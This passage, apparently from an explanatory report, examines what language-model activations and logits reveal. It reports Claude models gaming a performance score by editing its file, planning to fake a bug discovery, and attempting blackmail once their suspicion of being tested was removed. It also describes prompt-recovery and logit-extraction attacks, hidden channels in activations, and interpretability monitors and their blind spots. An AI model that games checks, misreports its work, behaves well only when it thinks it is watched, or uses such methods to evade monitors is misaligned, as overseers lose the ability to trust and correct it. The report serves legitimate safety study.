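Nazir and colleagues used this result to recover hidden prompts. They collected log-probabilities at several successive steps of the target model's answer, because some parts of a prompt have no visible effect until later in the text. They compressed each step to about D numbers and trained a second language model to reconstruct the prompt from them. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It recovered only 13% of prompts from a collection of ordinary conversations. The attacker must be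 able to obtain log-probabilities for a fixed set of tokens at every step and run chosen prompts through the model to produce training data.

### Recovering text from hidden states

Attackers who have the hidden states can do much better. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm, which builds on their injectivity theorem, recovers a prompt one token at a time by checking which token reproduces the observed activation. Work from 2026 shows that cruder methods also succeed.

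Słowikowski and Majewski attacked GPT-2 small using its last-layer hidden states. For each position, their method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token. It runs the model, measures how far the resulting hidden state is from the observed one, and uses the gradient to adjust the vector, repeating these steps up to 2,000 times. It then tests real tokens close to the vector one by one. With up to 10,000 candidates per position, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. On the same kind of prompt, SIPIT was faster, at 0.65 seconds per token, and recovered 100% exactly.

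Most of the slower method's errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, whose vectors lie close together. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, and these are more likely to be the sensitive part of a text. The attacker can tell whether the attack has worked without knowing the original text, because the hidden states match almost perfectly when every recovered token is right, while even one wrong token makes the mismatch accumulated by the end of the prompt about ten orders of magnitude larger.

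In both attacks, the attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. Split inference gives a company's server both. A phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a model and sends the activations to the server, which runs the rest. One purpose of this design is to keep the user's text private. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the design against a server whose operator follows the protocol but wants to learn about the users.

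Their attack adjusts the vectors for all the tokens at once until the model's first five blocks produce the activations that the server received, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. On patients' questions to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens, it recovered over 99% of the tokens for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Recovering a prompt from a general question-answering set took about seven minutes for Qwen3-8B on one consumer graphics card. Split inference without added defenses therefore gives users almost no protection from the server. When Fan and colleagues had the client add random noise to the activations, recovery for Qwen3-0.6B collapsed only at the highest noise level, which also made the server's answers useless.

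The hidden state at a single position is harder to exploit. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a way to recover a prompt's meaning without its exact words. The attacker first estimates one hidden vector of 2,048 numbers from physical measurements of a device running the model. A small network then expands this vector into a sequence that a pretrained language model uses to write a likely prompt. The attacker trains both parts on prompts run through a public copy of the model, so the attack requires a model with public weights, but it does not require access to the device's software.

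### How practical the leaks are

An attacker who wants to know whether a stranger's photograph contains a person needs labelled examples to train a probe. An attacker who can query the same model can create them by submitting pictures with known contents and recording the logits. In a test on two CLEVR attributes, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries, and that 100 were enough to beat chance even with only 20 logits visible. Attacks that recover text are even easier to prepare, because each prompt serves as its own label.

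However, the attacker's examples have to resemble the target. The probes were trained and tested on scenes from the same generator, with the same form of question. A probe trained on rendered spheres would probably work poorly on someone's holiday photographs, and a real attacker would have to guess what kind of picture and question to prepare for. The 5,000 queries are therefore closer to the minimum an attacker would need than to the typical number.

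Restricted access to logits is a more serious obstacle. The Apple researchers mention Gemini and several OpenAI models as services that show the top 20 logits, but not every model does. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user reports that this has been so since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If these unofficial accounts are right, the simplest form of the attack fails against many of the models people now use most. It can still be used against open models that a company serves with vLLM, a popular program that can return any number of logits.

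A service can leak logits without reporting them. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. This works for likely tokens, but the number of samples needed grows quickly as tokens become less likely. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million token to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million samples. When a model answers "yes" or "no" with near certainty, most of the informative tokens have probabilities about that low.

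Some services let users add a bias to any token's logit to make that token more or less likely, which makes the logits much easier to recover. A user can raise the bias on a token until it just overtakes the model's first choice, and the bias required equals the gap between the two logits. A binary search finds this value in a few dozen queries at most, even if the service returns only the output token.

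In exact arithmetic, this reveals the differences between logits but not their absolute values, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change which token is chosen. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that rounding can expose the constant too. 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one case, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. Both cases give the tokens the same probabilities, but with suitable biases the sums fall on different sides of 32, so they round differently and a different token can win. Chen and Gong recovered a pair of logits this way in at most 52 queries. An adaptive version of their method succeeded on all 128 test inputs to Qwen3-0.6B in each of three common serving programs.

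The clients in these experiments used their own inputs, so the attack did not expose another person's data. It also requires a service that always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same logits each time. Still, it shows that withholding logits is not enough if users can set biases. The attack would suit a user trying to learn about a hidden system prompt, because the same prompt applies to every query. Removing the bias setting would prevent this attack, but *PTP* (2026) reconstructs prompts from text outputs alone.

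It is less clear whether these results hold for the largest models. The models in the Apple study have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and GPT-2 small is very small by current standards. For hidden states, Fan and colleagues found that larger models tended to leak more. On general questions, the share of recovered tokens that were correct rose from 96% for the smallest Falcon3 model to 99% for the largest.

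The evidence for logits is thinner and points partly the other way. Under the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 57% of coding prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat but only 22% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. They suspect that more thorough training in safety and instruction-following made the newer model harder to attack. The two models are almost the same size, which suggests that how developers train a model can also affect how much it leaks.

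## The view that activations give a model room to hide messages or reasoning

Some researchers worry that activations could carry messages or reasoning steps that the people overseeing the model do not see. Unlike leaked private information, which is in the logits or hidden states whether or not anyone reads it, this content would be there because a later reader uses it. These researchers can point to an early case in which training accidentally produced hidden messages, and to the fact that an activation can hold much more information than a word of text.

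### How CycleGAN hid photographs in maps

CycleGAN is a 2017 method for converting images of one type into another. It needs a collection of each type, but not matching pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph.

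Training judges the two networks in two ways. Separate networks called discriminators learn to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G incur a penalty when the discriminators succeed. F and G also incur a cyclic consistency loss:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term measures how much a photograph x changes after conversion into a map and back. The second does the same for a map y. The two terms were meant to make F show the content of the photograph in the visible elements of the map. But Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs were too accurate. One perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey.

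To see why training rewarded this, take two photographs, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in the colour of a roof. Ordinary maps do not show roof colour, so a conventional mapmaker would draw the same map m for both. G would then produce the same photograph, G(m), in both cases, and its total error could not fall below a fixed minimum:

‖G(m) − x₁‖ + ‖G(m) − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

G cannot remove this error while the maps are identical, so F has to make them differ. If F drew the two roofs in their real colours, the discriminator would penalise the maps for not looking like real ones. A difference too faint for the discriminator to detect adds no penalty, and G can learn to convert it into the right colour. Training adjusts both networks at once, so when F happens to produce a faint pattern that G responds to, the loss falls and later updates strengthen both behaviours. Chu and colleagues found that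 as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a photograph they had chosen.

This objective rewards a map that looks ordinary and retains everything in the photograph. A faint pattern in the map meets both requirements, even though the objective does not explicitly reward hiding information.

Chu and colleagues located the pattern by boosting the contrast of the generated maps, which revealed texture in regions that look blank. They then found that adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that changed gradually from pixel to pixel did little harm. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine texture rather than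 in the visible map.

The code also had some structure. The researchers edited a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G's output contained both trees.

The pattern would not count as steganography under the classical definition, because a standard contrast filter exposes it. It only had to go undetected by the discriminator used in training. A message can therefore be hidden from that check and still be easy to find with another.

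The result is relevant to activations because the map, though an output of F, is also an intermediate stage in a longer computation from photograph to photograph. Chu and colleagues warn that models may behave in unintuitive ways whenever a training objective chains networks together. They suggest giving the maps a fourth image channel for the extra information, so that F would not need to hide it in the picture.

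Researchers now train language models with a similar round trip. *Natural language autoencoders* presents a method in which one copy of Anthropic's model Claude describes an activation in words and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, but Anthropic (2026) reports that the descriptions also read as plausible interpretations. CycleGAN's maps looked plausible too, so plausible descriptions could still carry some of the information as a code in their wording.

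### How much room there is

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a ratio of about 2,700 for activations of 2,560 numbers. When a model samples a token, it loses information that someone who reads only the text therefore can't see. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, lists some of it, including the alternatives, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty.

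The raw ceiling assumes that a reader can tell every possible bit pattern from every other. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses a more realistic formula for the capacity of one vector:

capacity = d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates that can usefully vary, and B is the number of values a reader can distinguish in each. At the raw ceiling, d_eff is 4,096 and B is 2¹⁶. Real models fall far short of this ceiling.

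One is noise, which blurs nearby values together and so reduces B. In *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, Murphy (2026) added random noise every time a part of GPT-2 small read the residual stream, then fine-tuned the model to work with the noise. The model behaved almost normally as long as its 25 reads could transmit a total of about 14,400 bits (10,000 nats). That is at most 580 bits per read on average, or about 5% of the raw ceiling for GPT-2 small's 768 numbers at 16 bits each.

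Murphy's result can support either side. If ordinary work needs so little precision, activations have a lot of room left for hidden messages. But layers that work well with coarse values may never have learned to make fine distinctions, in which case they couldn't read a message that depends on them.

Overlap between features also lowers the capacity. A model represents many features as directions in the same vector, and a reader looking for one of them picks up some of the others, so only coarse differences stand out. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes for a proof that each direction has only three meaningful values (the feature is absent, positive or negative). Under that assumption, each dimension holds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers holds roughly 6,500 bits. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*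 (2025) reports that the measured entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B rose as the text got longer and then levelled off, which also suggests a fixed limit.

A vector can also convey only as much as the model reading it can extract. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for a single input vector that would make it reproduce a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens. Because the model could have predicted part of each text without the vector, they also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 4,870 bits, or 7% of the vector's raw capacity. It was similar for text made of random words, at 4,540 bits.

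Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in that test, which supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to write the text unaided, a mistake in the first two tokens often ruined the rest. When they required perfect unaided reproduction, a vector still held 1,438 tokens on average, or about 4,400 bits. Capacity depended heavily on the model reading the vector. When they kept only the first four of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the cut, a vector held 400 tokens.

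By these figures, an activation can still hold nearly 300 times as much information as a token. But both studies found their vectors by a long search for each text, and neither shows that a model could produce such a vector itself. The vectors also interfered with the model's other work. When Tarasov and colleagues placed them before questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday descriptions continue, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though each vector encoded only the text of the question that followed it in full. To go unnoticed, a hidden message would need an encoding that interferes less, and nobody knows how much such an encoding could hold.

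### Algebra behind small talk

In *Steganography via internal activations is already possible in small language models*, Shirokov and Nachevsky (2025) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, carry a second text in its activations while it wrote an ordinary one. In each prompt, they told it to write up to seven sentences on a topic such as 3D modelling, solve a pair of linear equations for x without mentioning them, and give the answer at the end.

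Shirokov and Nachevsky attached a small network, called a Translator, to the model's final hidden states during the small talk. The Translator had to produce a worked solution from these states, with each position in the small talk standing for the token at the same position in the solution. They trained the model and the Translator together, with separate losses for the small talk, the hidden solution, the final answer, and general questions, the last to limit hallucination. As in CycleGAN, one part of the objective kept the visible output ordinary while another required it to come with extra information, but Shirokov and Nachevsky wanted the extra information to be there.

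The table gives the loss on held-out examples for each kind of Translator. Lower is better.

| Translator | Prompt | Loss on hidden solution | Loss on final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | Full | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attention layer | Ends after the equations | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Small neural networks, one per segment | Full | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Attention layer, with the penalty described below | Ends after the equations | 0.46 | 0.86 |
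| Linear maps, one per segment | Full | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Larger attention layer | Full | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Small neural networks, one per segment | Without the list of constraints | 0.62 | 0.84 |

A loss of 0.26 means the Translator typically gave the correct token a probability of about 77%, and a loss of 0.62 means about 54%. These figures somewhat overstate the result, because every solution follows the same template and a Translator can predict many of the brackets, equals signs and step labels without any information about the equations. The post gives no baseline that would separate such predictions from real recovery.

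The arithmetic was never fully right. In one example the equations were 9x − 2y = −1 and −9x − 2y = 17. The extracted text multiplied both by −2, subtracted one from the other and correctly reached −36x = 36. It then gave "x = 54 / (-54) = -1", which has the right value of x but the wrong numbers, and gave the final answer as 6. The small talk had problems too. The prompt asked for a few sentences on 6G research, but the model wrote about esports.

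Errors like 54 / (−54) suggested to Shirokov and Nachevsky that the model had found x earlier and was copying it into place. They tested this by activation patching, copying the original model's activations at chosen positions into the fine-tuned model's run on the same prompt. When they replaced the activations for all the equations except the line break at the end, the Translator could still extract a recognisable solution, though with garbled numbers. When they replaced only the line break, it could no longer extract a coherent solution. So the model did most of the computation, or at least gathered its results, at a single token at the end of the instruction, before it wrote any small talk.

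They then tried to make the model do the work during the small talk by penalising any change in the activations over the equations. The model became unstable and often hallucinated, and patching still located the work in the same place.

The hidden solution was therefore a copy of earlier work, not reasoning in progress. It also contained only a few dozen bits of information, because six small integers, all already in the prompt, determine every line of it. The model could not have used the solution where the Translator found it, because later positions attend to the input of each layer and so never read the output of the last one. Shirokov and Nachevsky acknowledge that the model may be unable to decode what it encodes. They also tried reading from layer 25 of 28, which later positions can access, and report that it made no difference.

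In the comments, readers objected to the word "steganography". One argued that the model had solved a pair of equations in a single pass at one token, which is normal behaviour, and that the title should be changed. This reader said that steganography replaces one text with another, whereas the residual stream is a continuous space that nobody can fully interpret, and people do not call everything in it a hidden message. Shirokov conceded that the experiments showed no hidden reasoning, but he defended the term for the wider idea of activations that produce one text while also encoding a second text that is missing from the visible output.

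The objection to the word "steganography" seems right. Steganography requires a signal's carrier to look ordinary, and nobody tested whether the fine-tuned model's activations did. Still, training produced the signal by rewarding its effect on a reader, so it was more than a by-product. "Covert channel" is a closer term, although the researchers who built this one had authorised it.

### Training, outsiders and the model itself

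Warnings about hidden content in activations tend not to distinguish between cases where training rewards hiding, where an outsider plants a message, and where a model hides something for its own ends. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Training can reward a model for hiding information. CycleGAN's training did this unintentionally, while Shirokov and Nachevsky designed theirs to do it. In both cases, the visible output had to look ordinary while carrying extra information, and a second model trained alongside the first could recover that information.

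A language model could meet the same conditions without a Translator. If a developer penalised certain steps in a model's written reasoning but still rewarded answers that depend on them, training would favour carrying out those steps in the model's activations, which its later positions could read through the key–value cache. This is the strongest reason to take the worry seriously, but it is an argument by analogy, since CycleGAN's hidden patterns were in images and the Llama experiment used an external reader for work the model had already finished.

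There is also direct evidence that outsiders can plant messages in activations. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that saved records of activations can carry a planted label that the detectors they tested missed. However, planted behaviour can leave traces. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found that probes on later layers detected secrets better in models fine-tuned to leak them than in the original models. Both results confirm that activations have spare room, but they aren't evidence of how a model would use it if nobody interfered.

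The evidence is weakest for models hiding content for their own ends. To do this, a model would need a goal that hiding serves and some control over its activations, which researchers have begun to test in ordinary models. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* examined whether models hide their reasoning without being prompted to, but it looked at their text, not their activations. In an earlier attempt without a Translator, Shirokov and Nachevsky fine-tuned a model to solve a secret problem during its small talk. According to Shirokov, the model instead began to print the answer before the small talk, and any secret circuit for the task "is not natural".

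Shirokov thought hidden reasoning was more likely to emerge in models that reason in vectors, though still improbable. These models feed their last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, so some of their reasoning never appears as text. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess this way and then altered the vectors. Replacing them all with one fixed vector, or adding noise, left the share of legal moves unchanged. Removing them did slight damage, and only setting them to exactly zero made the model collapse. The model had a private channel with plenty of room, but its play did not depend on what the channel contained. The study tested one model on one task, and training did not improve the model's choice of moves, so it may have had little reasoning to hide.

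## The view that leftover information makes oversight possible

The extra information in a model's activations could hide its reasoning, but it may also help an overseer find that reasoning. On this view, a model whose activations held only what the next answer required would be harder to check, because inspecting them would reveal little more than the answer. Since models keep much more than that, an overseer may be able to learn what a model has noticed or intends even when this doesn't appear in its text.

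An audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, illustrates what an overseer could gain. An auditing program prompted the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent research on interpreting neural networks. The program returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and described research progress that it had made up. An overseer could not tell from the reply alone whether the model had believed the results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to the model's activations at a point inside the results. The method returned a list of words that included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised a prompt injection,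 an attempt to manipulate a model through text planted in its input.

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. It estimates how the model's remaining layers would change the activation, whereas the logit lens skips those layers.

It does this with a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Suppose that raising the third number in a middle-layer activation by 0.01 raises the seventh number in the final residual stream by 0.02. The entry for that pair is then 2. Attention can carry the effect of the change to later positions, so Gurnee and colleagues include those as well. They average the tables over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

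J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The words with the highest scores form the list.

An activation can promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. Averaging over many texts leaves the words that the activation tends to promote in general, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as concepts the model is ready to put into words. The tuned lens, which the Apple study used, is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer early. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

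### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word on the list is decodable, but the model may not be using it. To test whether a model uses such a word, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and in the middle layers the J-lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The J-lens assigns each word a direction in activation space. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" direction and how much of the "ant" direction the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

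h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant) · (v_ant − v_spider)

The v's are the two directions and the c's are the amounts. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit would leave it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else unchanged. The researchers made this edit at every position and let the model continue. It answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. If "spider" had been an unused trace, the swap would not have changed the answer.

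The swap might instead have edited the answer directly, if the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has calculated the answer. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

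The researchers also asked how much of a concept's effect the J-lens captures. They built a separate probe for each hidden concept and split its direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the edit from altering the J-lens part later in the computation. Earlier work by Tiwari and colleagues had shown that a direction can be easy to read but have little effect.

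Failed swaps are harder to interpret. When the researchers swapped one country for another, answers about attributes such as capitals and languages changed to match in 42 of 48 trials, but the same kind of edit never worked for number words. The model may process small numbers differently, or its directions for them may not match those the J-lens finds.

### A suspicion that changed behaviour

The model needs "spider" to reach "8", so the word is relevant to the task even though the model never says it. A scenario that Anthropic uses to test for blackmail is a much clearer case of surplus information affecting behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email, and it discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that day.

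Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail", as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Early in the prompt, the J-lens also listed "fake" and "fictional". The model's stated job is to assist with the company's email, and doing that job properly rules out blackmail whether the situation is real or staged.

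The model's response depended on information in its activations about whether the scenario was artificial. Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 words and word fragments associated with artificial situations, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed their directions from the activations at every position. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with the directions removed and 30 times with them intact. Removing the directions lowered the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that this was a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%).

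Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability of all 13 attempts occurring in the edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. General damage to the model is harder to rule out, because the experiment compared edited runs only with unedited ones, and words such as "testing" and "experiment" have many uses besides recognising a test. Removing 28 unrelated words would have been a useful control.

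In most of the edited runs the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation, so its suspicion was only one of the reasons for its good behaviour. This is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on such tests, because the result of 0 in 180 was partly due to the model recognising the test. The figure of 7% is also a poor estimate of what the model would do in a real company, since removing a suspicion from its activations differs from giving it a convincing situation.

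This kind of suspicion seems to be common. Gurnee and colleagues scored how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words in Claude Opus 4.6. Twelve of 16 sets of test prompts scored higher than real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and ten scored higher than real chats. Rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary use lowered the score on all eleven sets where they tried it, and eight of the drops were statistically significant. They acknowledge that the score is crude, because "fictional" can also come up in a conversation about novels.

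### Signs of deception

Other examples from the same research concern a model's intentions. During an audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

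An overseer could discover this edit from the record of the model's actions, without the J-lens. The word list adds evidence that the model represented the edit as deceptive. In another case from the audit, the list also provided an earlier warning. After failing to find a bug in some code, the model decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared on the list at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

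Neither case included a swap or a removal, so neither shows that these words influenced what the model did. A training experiment offers some evidence that related words can. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. They asked it for progress reports on tasks in which an agent had fabricated a bug, and scored the reports from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

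Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also describes a model whose training led it to write subtly sabotaged code. According to the full paper, researchers first trained the model on artificial documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave more widely. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats but not in longer coding work.

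Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the model after each of these three stages, and to a comparison model that had gone through none of them. They made each reply start with "I" and read the activations at that word as a list of words. For a request to write a program that checks credit card numbers, the comparison model's list included "code", "request" and "prompt", while the lists for the three altered versions included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 requests, words about deception were frequent in the altered versions and almost absent from the comparison model.

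The researchers describe these words as a representation of deceptive intent. However, the words were already frequent after the first stage, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. At that point they may have reflected only the documents the model was trained on. The later changes fit the researchers' interpretation better, since the words became more frequent after reinforcement learning and less frequent after safety training.

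A similar trace appeared in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. When someone asked it for 17 times 23, the J-lens listed "reward" and "bias", though multiplication requires neither concept. Neither word appeared on the J-lens lists for the comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them in the altered model.

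### Getting models to reveal secrets

Reading activations is not always the best way to find out what a model is withholding. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared it with methods that use only text. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
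- Another followed an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that its prompt contained in Base64, a standard code for writing data as plain characters.
- The last gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret.

The most successful methods made the model finish a sentence that someone else had started. In a prefill attack, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" for the model to continue. In user persona sampling, the model completes a message from the user, on the theory that its training in secrecy applies mainly to its role as assistant. When prompts asked directly for the secret, both methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Those tasks were not equally hard, since the auditor had five attempts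 at the instruction and guessing would give the right gender half the time.

Both methods did poorly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of the secret. These tools were more useful on ordinary questions, which the model needed the secret to answer.

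An earlier draft of the study overstated how well the internal methods worked, because two of the models had been trained only on material related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in their activations. For the final version, the researchers mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. Models with deliberately implanted goals, like the two that the J-lens exposed, may be easier to read for the same reason.

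These results weaken the case for inspecting activations, since the simpler methods worked better. But the auditor always knew what kind of secret it was looking for, which an overseer often would not know. The J-lens can show an overseer words such as "fake" or "reward" even if they hadn't thought to ask about them.

### Descriptions in sentences

A list of words cannot express relationships between concepts, so researchers have tried to get whole sentences out of activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder, the describe-and-reconstruct method that Anthropic applied to Claude, describes activations without being asked questions.

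Both can also confabulate, producing fluent statements with no basis in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues think the risk is greater for autoencoders because an autoencoder's two models train together, so the one that reconstructs activations can learn to use details the other invents. CycleGAN's networks developed a private code in a similar way.

Gurnee and colleagues compared methods by having an automated investigator assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with an autoencoder on four of the transcripts. In the fifth, a rule rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found too vague. The J-lens scored 4.5 out of 10, while the autoencoder scored 10.

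In the remaining transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian that early, and the investigator scored 6.0 with it, against 9.9 with the autoencoder. But the correct answers came from an earlier study that had established them using the autoencoder, so this comparison can't show whether the J-lens missed something real or the autoencoder's output was wrong.

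Gurnee and colleagues also tried a compromise, the oracle lens, which proposes short phrases and checks how well they account for the activation. They fixed the reconstructing model in advance so it could not adapt to invented details. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the J-lens could give only "black". After a statistical adjustment, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, so this method also leaves most of an activation undescribed.

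### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens covers a small part of a model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of its directions are typically active at once, and that these account for no more than 10% of the variance in activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller still. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens showed about six of the words at any point, and only one or two in any layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that many of the 25 directions describe different aspects of the same thing.

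Routine behaviour can bypass this part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this part of its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it broke lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing on the J-lens's lists, although numbers did appear when someone asked how long a line was. A model that had practised sabotage often enough might likewise carry it out with nothing suspicious on the lists. The researchers do not claim that monitoring with the J-lens is sufficient.

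The J-lens can also miss content that has no single-word name. "Prompt injection" appears in its lists as two separate words, and a more abstract idea may be spread over many. Even when every word is right, the list does not show how the words relate, so "user", "lie" and "assistant" would leave open who is lying to whom. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether the activations there contain nothing of this kind or the J-lens fails to read it.

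An overseer can also read too much into a list. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, points out in the commentary that models recall facts before they need them. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" whether or not the text goes on to mention either. Similarly, "blackmail" could appear when a model reads about an executive's affair because the two subjects often occur together, so its presence would not show that the model was considering blackmail.

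Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so they are not unique to Claude. He expects the J-lens to be moderately useful to auditors as a source of hypotheses, but he also expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation.

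## Does task-irrelevant context change what a model writes?

On the by-product view, a model can carry a fact it does not need without that fact affecting its output. Sometimes, though, what a model carries does affect its output. When Anthropic's researchers removed a model's suspicion that it was in a test, it sometimes attempted blackmail. But that suspicion was relevant to how the model should act. A stricter test is to check whether facts unrelated to the task, such as a stranger's favourite animal or a number the model must keep secret, change the ordinary text it writes. If they do, the by-product may leak the fact to a reader who has only the text, without logits or hidden states.

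### Yellow and the school bus

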